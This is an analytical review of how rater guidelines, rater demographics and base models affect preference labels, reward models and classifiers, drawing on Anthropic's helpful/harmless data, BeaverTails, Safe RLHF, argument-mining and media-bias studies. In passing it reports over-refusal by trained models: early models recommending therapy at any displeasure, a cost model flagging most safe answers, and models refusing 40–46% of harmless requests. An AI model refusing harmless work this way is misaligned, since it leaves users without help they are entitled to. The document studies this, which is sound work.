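The instruction experiments on classifiers changed the question but kept the items fixed. Developers of early chat models wanted assistants that were both helpful and harmless, so they also asked their raters different questions, but not always about the same items. The main datasets date from 2022 to 2024 and contain answers from models far weaker than today's, so their designs are now more interesting than their scores.

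### Two questions about different conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which comes from two tasks. In both, crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two possible answers at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer, so training treated the other answer as the better one.

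Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 11 mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one kind scored "significantly worse than chance" on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a much lower score means the model had learned a rule that usually picked the wrong answer, such as favoring whichever answer does what the user asks.

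This looks like a large effect of the instructions, but as with PRISM, the difference in conversations alone could produce it. Even if every worker had been given the same instructions, a reward model trained only on ordinary requests could learn to favor compliance and would then get most choices about burglary wrong.

The question also shaped the conversations, because the answer a worker chose became part of the conversation. Conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on in the helpfulness data and to get worse in the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues think this affected their chat models. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. After the first turn, the harmlessness data rarely showed a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so the models learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. Reversing the question was not a simple remedy,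 because some workers in early trials found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer, and they made mistakes.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first recognize the type of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models handled the mixture better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

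### Two rankings of the same answers

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team at Peking University, separated the questions from the conversations in *BeaverTails*. They took provocative prompts from existing collections, including one of Anthropic's, and had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write several answers to each. About 70 workers then labeled the answers in two stages:

1. A worker read a prompt with one answer and checked the pair for 14 kinds of harm. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any kind.
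2. A worker read a prompt with several answers, each marked safe or unsafe, and ranked the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

The guidelines told workers to ignore safety, law and morality when rating helpfulness and to judge only whether the answer gave the person what they wanted, so a more detailed crime plan counted as more helpful. For harmlessness, the best answer was the one that did most to remove the risk in the question. A flat refusal counted as safe, but less so than an answer with advice, legal facts or moral guidance.

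The larger of the two BeaverTails releases has 361,903 comparisons on each criterion. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure in *Safe RLHF* to train chat models over three rounds. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) followed with *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which covers 19 kinds of harm and includes answers from newer Llama-based models. People and AI labeled it jointly.

### One pair with opposite labels

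One BeaverTails prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B's answer was to plan ahead, distract the employees and wear inconspicuous clothes. The answer from a model trained on BeaverTails was that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. Ji and colleagues print the two answers to compare the models, not as a labeled pair, but annotators following their guidelines would almost certainly label Alpaca-7B's answer more helpful and the refusal more harmless.

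A single reward model trained on both labels would get contradictory training signals. Its total penalty would be lowest if it gave each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so it would learn nothing from the pair. In Anthropic's data, the conversation usually shows which standard applies, but here the prompt is the same for both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related problem. When its developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

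Ji and colleagues therefore trained two models. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score, R, using the Bradley–Terry method. The cost model gives it a harmfulness score, C. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), their penalties for this pair are

reward model: −ln σ(R(plan) − R(refusal))

cost model: −ln σ(C(plan) − C(refusal)) − ln σ(C(plan)) − ln σ(−C(refusal)).

The last two terms come from the safety labels and push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If the plan's cost is 2 and the refusal's is −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 2.18, because the refusal now has a positive cost.

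The extra terms are needed because a ranking shows only which answer is safer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked the preferred answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and classified 82.2% of them as unsafe.

On held-out BeaverTails data, the reward model predicted 78.1% of the helpfulness choices. The cost model predicted 74.4% of the harmlessness choices and 95.6% of the safety labels. But the cost model's zero point may not be reliable on other data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, reports that in a later test the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

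### How often the rankings conflict

Ji and colleagues do not report how often the two BeaverTails rankings conflict, but we can estimate it roughly. They found no significant correlation between the reward model's helpfulness scores and the safety labels. If the same holds within pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer, the more helpful answer is the unsafe one about half the time. Not all of these conflicts would reflect a real difference between the criteria, because workers often disagreed even when using the same criterion. Two workers who compared the same answers agreed 62.4% of the time on helpfulness and 60.9% of the time on harmlessness.

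The lack of correlation suggests a weaker tension than Anthropic's worse-than-chance scores do. The different conversations may have exaggerated the conflict in Anthropic's data. The BeaverTails guidelines may also have reduced the conflict in that dataset by treating useful advice as a sign of safety. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "harmful" meant, so "harmlessness" is not quite the same criterion in the two datasets.

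### The effect on chat models

All three Peking University papers compare chat models trained on the two separate rankings with models trained on a single ranking of overall quality. The table shows how often judges preferred each trained model to the same model before this training.

| Data and starting model | One overall ranking: helpfulness | One overall ranking: harmlessness | Two rankings: helpfulness | Two rankings: harmlessness |
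|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65.1% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on two rankings did better in every row, but their training method differed along with the question put to raters. Models with one ranking were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Models with two were trained with the Safe RLHF algorithm, which maximizes reward minus λ times cost and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds a limit. They also had safety labels, which the single ranking lacks.

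The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues also trained Alpaca1 on the two BeaverTails rankings. Its win rate for helpfulness was 76.8%, compared with 85.6% for Alpaca-7B in the original paper. The difference between these two similar experiments is larger than any advantage of two rankings over one in the PKU-SafeRLHF rows.

Dai and colleagues report that separate questions also made labeling more consistent. Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference for the same first-round answers. But agreement on each separate question in BeaverTails was about the same as that 61.7%, so splitting the question does not guarantee more agreement.

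Another experiment by Dai and colleagues better isolates the effect of the criterion, although they designed it to test their algorithm. They trained Alpaca-7B with a fixed weight on cost instead of the adjustable λ, and tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01, the model learned almost entirely from the helpfulness labels, and at 100 almost entirely from the harmlessness labels. The starting model, answers, workers and algorithm stayed the same. GPT-4 judged that the lowest and highest weights each improved one quality and worsened the other. This is good evidence that the question workers are asked affects how a chat model behaves, at least on provocative prompts. Moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF with the same labels, so the algorithm probably accounts for part of the advantage in the table.

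*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, by varying the weights on the two sets of labels between 0.2 and 0.8. It scored the answers with the judge models supplied with BeaverTails. These scores measure how well the chat models learned the BeaverTails standards, but other people might not find the answers safer or more helpful.

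### What still changes along with the question

Anthropic's two tasks differ in both g and the prompts and answers (q), while the two BeaverTails rankings share q. Differences between conversations therefore cannot explain why those rankings differ, but several features of the labeling process still could.

The order of the tasks may have affected the helpfulness rankings. Workers saw the safety labels before they ranked anything, and when one answer in a pair was safe and the other unsafe, the labels already determined the harmlessness ranking. Seeing "unsafe" beside an answer could make a worker reluctant to call it helpful. But a worker asked for two separate rankings might assume they should differ, and so be more willing to call the unsafe answer helpful. Such effects are plausible because Kern and colleagues found that the layout of a form can change labels even when the definitions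 stay the same. Researchers could test for them by hiding the safety labels and randomly assigning each worker to rank either helpfulness or harmlessness.

The workers' training may also have affected the rankings. Dai and colleagues found in early discussions that workers could have trouble understanding the artificial separation of the two criteria, so they wrote guides to explain it. They kept only 70 of about 200 candidates, each of whom had matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers on a test. They also checked at least a tenth of every batch and required 90% agreement. The rankings therefore come from workers who had learned to keep the criteria apart. People who had only read the two questions might give more similar rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

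The workers also all came from China, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data. The instructions reflect a national setting too. In the BeaverTails guidelines, one example of violence and incitement is encouraging users to join demonstrations, and the first category of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF, endangering national security, includes "splitting the country". Workers elsewhere might interpret these rules differently or resist applying them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the AI that helped with the labeling also influenced the result.

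Finally, nearly all the prompts in BeaverTails are provocative. For ordinary prompts, such as a question about pasta, the more helpful answer is seldom the more dangerous one, so it would probably matter much less whether raters judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Relabeling fixed pairs in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have relabeled existing answers, often using rules or AI judges instead of human raters. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained some models on 443 answer pairs labeled by a rule-based system and others on the same pairs labeled by an AI judge. The models trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless requests, compared with 45.6% for those trained on the judge's labels. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.4 points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups refused toxic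 requests at nearly the same rate, 85.0% and 84.8% respectively.

Changing the labels alone can therefore change how often a model refuses. The two labelers differed in more than their instructions, so the experiment does not measure the effect of new guidelines on people. The rule-based system had also selected the pairs, and the judge might have produced a different model if it had selected them itself.

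*CourtGuard* (2026) compares the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF with judgments under a stricter rubric. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline answers, which had a neutral tone but gave facts that could help someone do harm. These changes are in labels for single answers, but they suggest where new guidelines would change preferences too.

An experiment with human raters would have to account for people changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answer pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons, although the instructions had not changed. If new guidelines changed 40% of the labels in a similar task, most of those changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Researchers would need a control group that relabels the pairs under the old guidelines. They should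 also record how strong each preference is, because the ten participants were less consistent when they had called an answer only slightly better. If raters reversed a strong preference, that would be better evidence that the new guidelines caused the change.

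## Crossing guidelines with rater groups

Detailed guidelines can make raters agree more, but a developer may also want to know whether the guidelines reduce differences between groups of raters. Suppose that when people give their own opinions, women call 40% of a set of posts hateful and men call 30% hateful. A second experiment, with women only, finds that detailed guidelines lower the women's figure to 35%. This doesn't show how the guidelines affect the 10-point gap, because the experiment didn't include men. If the men's figure under the guidelines is 25%, the gap stays the same. The gap disappears if their figure is 35% and doubles if it is 15%.

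Randomly assigning the guidelines within a mixed pool doesn't solve the problem if researchers report only the overall result, which can hide different effects on each group. Researchers need a separate average for every combination. If y(g, r) is the average label from group r under guidelines g, the change in the gap is

[y(g1, r1) − y(g1, r2)] − [y(g2, r1) − y(g2, r2)].

The interaction between guidelines and rater group is harder to estimate than either effect alone, because it contains the chance errors of four averages.

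### Four definitions of an argument

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) crossed four guidelines with four groups of Americans: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. The annotators read sentences from the web about cloning or the minimum wage and decided whether each one contained a claim or argument. The researchers took the guidelines from four earlier research projects and edited them to work on single sentences about these two topics.

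Each of 1,013 people recruited through Prolific received one guideline at random and about ten sentences. Each of the 16 combinations of guideline and rater group had 61 to 66 people, who together labeled all 600 sentences once. Every sentence therefore has one label from each combination, so differences between sentences can't explain differences between groups.

The table shows what each guideline required and whether the mix of labels differed significantly by politics, gender or age.

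| Guideline | What a sentence must contain | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| 2 | A claim that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | not significant |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

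The paper's label rates appear only in charts and range from roughly 40% to 70%. Every group found the fewest arguments under guideline 4, which has the most requirements. Under guidelines 2 to 4, men found more arguments than women, conservatives found more than liberals, and conservative men found the most. The largest gap between two groups using the same guideline was about 15 percentage points. Conservative men differed most from liberal women, while conservative women were closer to liberal men than to conservative men.

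Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the guidelines' complexity doesn't explain the differences in disparity. Another possible explanation is that only guideline 1 did not require annotators to consider how a sentence bears on the topic. People's politics may influence their judgment of whether a sentence helps the case for a higher minimum wage more than their judgment of whether it states an opinion. For example, one sentence reports that the White House proposed raising the minimum wage to $10.10. Under guideline 3, both conservatives called it a supporting argument and both liberals called it no argument. Under guideline 4, all four people rejected it. This example is only an illustration, because it is a single sentence with one person per combination.

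### Did the guidelines change the gaps?

The researchers did not test for the interaction that the table suggests. They tested each guideline separately, and the same underlying gap can easily be significant under one guideline and not under another. Roughly 125 liberals and 125 conservatives used each guideline. If people's strictness has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap between the two groups will typically vary by about 3 points by chance, and the difference between the gaps under two guidelines will typically vary by more than 4. A gap of 3 points under guideline 1 would then not be significant and a gap of 8 points under guideline 2 would be, but chance could easily produce the 5-point difference between them.

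The separate tests also treat the 2,400 labels under each guideline as independent, although each person supplied about ten of them. This makes the p-values too small. Under guidelines 2 and 3, annotators judged whether a sentence was for or against the topic, and the tests used those full answers. Some of the political gap there could therefore be disagreement about which side an argument supports. Such disagreement can't explain the gaps under guideline 4, where annotators could only accept or reject a sentence.

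The labels are public, so other researchers could fit one statistical model to all of them, with terms for the guideline, the group, their interaction, the individual annotator and the sentence. Until someone does, the evidence that the guidelines changed the gaps is only suggestive. The evidence that groups differed under guidelines 3 and 4 is stronger, because several of those p-values would remain significant after a fairly large correction.

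A small gap in label rates also doesn't mean that groups chose the same sentences. Guideline 1 had the smallest gaps in rates but low agreement between groups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of group differences, but each group gave each sentence only one label under each guideline. Without a second label from the same group for comparison, ordinary disagreement between individuals could also explain the low agreement.

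### Classifiers trained on each group's labels

The researchers also trained BERT, the small language model used in several of the labeling experiments above, on each of the 16 sets of labels. Each classifier learned from the 300 sentences on one topic and was tested on the other topic. The scores below, calculated from the paper's results, average each classifier's performance against all four groups' labels under the same guideline.

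| Guideline | Trained on liberal women | Trained on liberal men | Trained on conservative women | Trained on conservative men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The choice of rater group seems to matter a great deal under guideline 2 and hardly at all under guideline 1. Oddly, the classifier trained on conservative men's labels under guideline 2 matched liberal women's labels better (0.72) than the classifier trained on liberal women's own labels did (0.51).

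The scoring method may explain this. The scores are F1 scores, which balance two things: how many of the true arguments a classifier finds, and how many of the sentences it flags are true arguments. A classifier that calls every sentence an argument finds all of them. If a share p of the sentences are arguments, its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.72 when p is 56%. A classifier could therefore reach 0.72 without learning to recognize arguments at all. Conservative men labeled the most sentences as arguments, so classifiers trained on their labels may simply have said "argument" more often. That would still be an effect of the rater group on a trained model, but the higher score would not mean better judgment.

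A pilot study on Mechanical Turk shows that these classifiers can greatly exaggerate differences in label rates. Under guideline 2, liberal women labeled 81% of all the sentences as arguments and conservative men labeled 34%. Of the two classifiers trained on each group's labels for the cloning sentences, one flagged 95% of the minimum wage sentences and the other flagged 7%.

The pilot also shows why the number of people in each group matters. Women in the pilot found arguments in 68% of sentences on average and men in 46%, the opposite of the pattern in the main study. The researchers could not balance the groups on Mechanical Turk, and in one combination a single person labeled all 600 sentences. The apparent gender difference may therefore reflect the habits of a few prolific workers.

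In another test, the researchers trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences with their original labels and compared its predictions with each group's labels. The predictions matched conservative men's labels least well, or tied for least well, under every guideline. The difference between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was only 0.02 to 0.04, and it was largest under guideline 1, which had shown no significant gap in label rates. Because the test used only one model, it shows whose judgments the original dataset resembles but not how training on a different rater pool's labels would have changed the model.

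### Three concepts of media bias

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, ran another test of definitions, which they preregistered. They asked 354 people in the United States to read six of 300 news articles each and rate every article from 1 to 6 for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, a participant saw one of three concepts, chosen at random, in a short or a long version. The long version added explanation and two more examples without changing the concept.

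The three concepts of linguistic bias were loaded word choice, grammar that hides who did something, and demeaning labels. An article that says police "crushed a mob" is biased under the first concept, and one that says benefits "were cut" without naming the minister who cut them is biased under the second. Participants rated the same collection of articles 3.77 on average for word choice, 3.40 for grammar and 2.97 for labels.

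| Kind of bias | Largest difference between concepts, in points | Share of variance explained by the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | about 0.8 | 0.044 |
| Gender | about 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Context | about 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Political | about 0.2 | 0.003 |

The share of variance compares the spread between the three averages with the spread of all the individual ratings. Most of the spread in individual ratings comes from differences between articles and people, so an effect with a share of only 0.044 can still move the average rating by most of a point. Definition length had a detectable effect only on linguistic bias, where the long definitions raised ratings by 0.26 points.

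All four concept effects were statistically significant, but the ones for political and context bias are fragile. The analysis allowed for repeated ratings of the same article but not for the six ratings from each person. If differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, those six ratings carry about as much information about the average as three independent ones. The test statistics would then fall by about half, and only the linguistic and gender effects would remain significant.

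Wessel and colleagues also chose definitions as far apart as they could defend. Two research teams that both set out to measure loaded language would probably differ less. The guidelines in the argument study better reflect ordinary variation between projects, since different teams had already used versions of them to collect data.

### Politics as a background variable

Wessel and colleagues recorded participants' political orientation, from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and their attitudes to gender. They used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen limit. For all four kinds of bias, they ruled out effects larger than 0.10 points in either direction.

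The paper does not state the unit for this limit, so it is unclear how reassuring the result is. If the limit applies to the whole difference between very liberal and very conservative people, politics made almost no difference to average ratings. If it applies to each step on the eight-point scale, people at opposite ends could differ by up to 0.7 points. If it applies to one standard deviation of political orientation, about 2.3 steps, they could differ by about 0.3 points. Either of the last two differences would be larger than the effect of changing the concept of political bias.

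The paper reports a test of whether the effect of changing the definition depended on gender attitudes, and the interaction between those attitudes and the concept also fell within the 0.10 limit. It reports no such test for political orientation, although the study's design allowed one, so it does not show that a definition has the same effect on liberals and conservatives.

Other researchers could run the missing test, because Wessel and colleagues have released their data as MUDD, the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset, but the test could detect only a large interaction. With 354 people divided among three concepts and two political camps, each combination would have about 59 people. If ratings of linguistic bias vary as much between people as assumed above, the estimated change in the political gap would have a margin of error of nearly half a point.

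MUDD also contains 28,800 ratings from four language models that received the same definitions. Changing the concept of linguistic bias shifted the models' average ratings by 1.1 to 1.5 points, more than it shifted people's. For gender bias, the shift ranged from 0.96 points for GPT-4o to 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, which rated nearly every article as unbiased. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore make the labels more sensitive to the definition, though how much depends on the model and the question.

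### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found differences between groups that seemed to depend on the guidelines. Wessel and colleagues found that definitions mattered and that politics had little effect on average. Both can be right, partly because the tasks differ. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) shows that the question can matter even when the texts stay the same. Annotators' party affiliation was significantly related to how they labeled the subject of comments about COVID-19 vaccines, but not to whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or felt regret. Wessel and colleagues' result also doesn't mean that politics is irrelevant to labeling political texts in general. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports experiments in the Netherlands and the United States in which annotators' ideology or political knowledge could affect their judgments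 of political stances.

The studies also measured politics differently. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives of each gender, so they could see that conservative men differed from the other groups. Wessel and colleagues used political orientation as a covariate, a background variable the analysis adjusts for. An effect concentrated in one group can look negligible when it is estimated as a slope. For example, if conservative men rate articles 0.4 points higher than everyone else and half of conservatives are men, conservatives as a whole will be only 0.2 points above liberals, which is 0.04 points per step when spread over five steps of the orientation scale.

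Averaging over articles can also hide political differences. The 300 articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. If liberals rate right-leaning articles 4 and left-leaning articles 3, while conservatives do the reverse, both groups average 3.5 on an even mix. Political orientation would then have no average effect, even though the groups disagreed by a full point on every article. A classifier trained on one group's ratings would still learn to judge left-leaning and right-leaning articles differently. Testing for an interaction between the rater's orientation and the outlet's leaning would reveal this.

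In the argument study, instructions and identity can be compared directly only through the classifiers' F1 scores. The largest difference in average score was 0.24 between two guidelines and 0.16 between two groups. This is slight evidence that the guidelines had the stronger influence, but F1 depends on how many sentences people label as arguments, so a strict guideline lowers the score even if the classifier learns it equally well. In the media bias study, the choice of concept clearly mattered more than orientation for linguistic bias. For political bias, the comparison is unresolved because the unit of the limit is unclear.

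Neither study trained a chat model. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained small classifiers, and Wessel and colleagues trained no model at all.

### Asking raters to look for evidence

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) gives clearer evidence that the way researchers set a task can narrow a political gap. The study randomly assigned American crowdworkers to three procedures for rating how misleading a news article was. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and submit a link, and others reviewed links that the searchers had found. Under each procedure, 18 liberals and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles.

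Liberals' and conservatives' average ratings correlated at 0.82 with no research, 0.88 with individual searches and 0.90 with shared links. The increases appeared in at least 99% of random resamples of the articles. This analysis compares the size of the political gap under different instructions, unlike the separate tests in the argument study.

Higher correlations don't necessarily mean that the two sides moved closer together. If each person's ratings become less erratic, the group averages will correlate better even when the underlying disagreement stays the same. The study's figures allow a rough correction. If single ratings correlate at ρ, the averages of two random panels of 18 should correlate at

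18ρ / (1 + 17ρ).

With the reported values of ρ, this gives 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 for the three procedures. Dividing the observed correlations by these figures gives 0.88, 0.93 and 0.95, so most of the improvement remains.

The improvement varied by collection. On political articles from one collection, the correlation rose from 0.69 to about 0.80 with either kind of research. On a second collection, it rose only from 0.83 to at most 0.85. The search procedure also led more people to drop out. About 2,200 people had to start for 622 to qualify, compared with about 1,500 when no research was required. Those who remained may have been more conscientious, which could explain some of the improvement. This objection is weaker for shared links, where about 1,600 people started and the correlation was highest.

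Other procedures may draw out differences between raters instead of reducing them. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had some raters talk to a chatbot about their own experiences before labeling ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. These raters saw more harm in the posts and agreed with each other less than raters who did not have the conversation. On a five-point scale, their average harm rating was 0.40 points higher among people recruited for having no direct experience of the topic and 0.28 points higher among people who had it.

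Munir and colleagues say the effect was larger for people without direct experience, but they did not test the 0.12-point difference. Judging by the p-values for the two groups, its standard error is about 0.17, so the effect could also be the same in both groups or larger among people with experience. The topics were also unbalanced. Of the raters who talked to the chatbot, 60% labeled posts about immigration, compared with 45% of those who did not. Comparing the groups within each topic would remove that problem, but would leave only six people in each combination for religion and gender.

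## The same preference data on different pretrained models

Most of the experiments so far changed the labels or the people who gave them. To change only b in v(b, g, r), researchers train different base models on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

Developers usually choose a base model for accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports gains of 3% to 14% from replacing Meta's Llama 3 with the best model of similar size. Christian and colleagues asked whether the choice also affects which values a reward model favors.

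### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. Google's Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000. Because the vocabulary is finite, researchers can score every token as an answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

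One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten public reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently two models ranked tokens.

The 2026 paper tests this pattern with word lists. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals, from communion, which concerns relationships. An existing dictionary lists words for each, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability" for agency and "love", "family" and "friendship" for communion. Many entries are just the beginnings of words. The researchers completed these by hand, because automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter" and "wing". The resulting lists contain 963 words, including 162 nouns.

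They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The negative versions help check whether a reward model scores a word highly regardless of the question. This could happen with common tokens, which the 2025 paper found that reward models overvalue. If a high score for "freedom" reflects a value, the word should rank high as the best thing and low as the worst.

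### Ten public reward models

Four of the ten reward models use Gemma 2 and six use Llama 3. On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the results were normally distributed, a random result from the family with the higher average would be higher than a random result from the other about 61% of the time.

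The paper describes Llama models as preferring agency, but only in comparison with Gemma. The Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also used a dictionary of five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Only care passed the check with negative questions. The Gemma models ranked care words higher than the Llama models did when the question was about the best thing, and lower when it was about the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction on both kinds of question, so one family may give those words higher scores whatever the question. The fairness difference was significant only on positive questions.

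Ten models are also a small sample. There are only 210 ways to divide them into groups of four and six, so shuffling the family labels among the models could not give a p-value below about 0.005. Some of the paper's permutation tests have p-values below 0.001, so they must count different wordings of the question as separate observations. More wordings make the results for these ten models more precise but provide little evidence about other reward models built on Gemma or Llama.

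The models also differ in developer, training data and size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have 8 billion or fewer. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models and then trained their own reward models.

### How the base model enters the tuned model

The mathematics of preference optimization shows why a base model's tendencies can survive training. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximize

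Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in these steps:

1. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].
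2. The products π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide each by Z to get a set of probabilities, π\*(y).
3. The quantity to maximize is now β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π\*(y)].
4. The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second is the divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best choice is therefore π = π\*.

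The tuned model is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

so it is proportional to the base model times e^(r/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

Christian and colleagues write the multiplier as e^(βr) and the penalty weight as 1/β, so their β in this formula is the reciprocal of the usual one. A penalty weight of 0.1 means β is 0.1 in this report and 10 in their version.

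Suppose one base model outputs "Freedom" 20% of the time and another 60%, and both otherwise output "Love". Training both with β = 1 on a reward that is one point higher for "Freedom" multiplies the odds of "Freedom" by e, or about 2.72. The first model's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the second's from 1.5 to 4.08, so they now output "Freedom" about 40% and 80% of the time, still 40 points apart.

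The formula describes the ideal result, which real training only approximates. It also takes the reward as given, but the reward model may inherit tendencies from its own base model. If it does, a developer who builds both the chat model and the reward model on Llama lets Llama influence the result twice, through π₀ and through r. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that performance after reinforcement learning depends on whether the two models share a lineage, but this finding does not extend to values.

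### The reward implied by two models

Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. The equation works for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π\*, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The paper puts β in the usual place in this equation, despite the reversal in its earlier formula.

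Used directly, the equation gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If Gemma gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference in logarithms by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 45%. The score is ½ × 0.50 × ln 9, or about 0.55, while the stray symbol's score is only about three billionths. To test this measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words associated with authority. When they compared the copy with the original, those words had the ten highest scores.

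They then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the 85,517 tokens that both models have. "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" the second lowest, −0.39. The asterisks that mark bold type had the lowest, −0.51, so a difference in formatting was as large as the difference in values. The first token also doesn't always identify the answer. Two of Llama's other high-scoring tokens were "Friend" and "Har", which may be the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", and both words would count toward communion.

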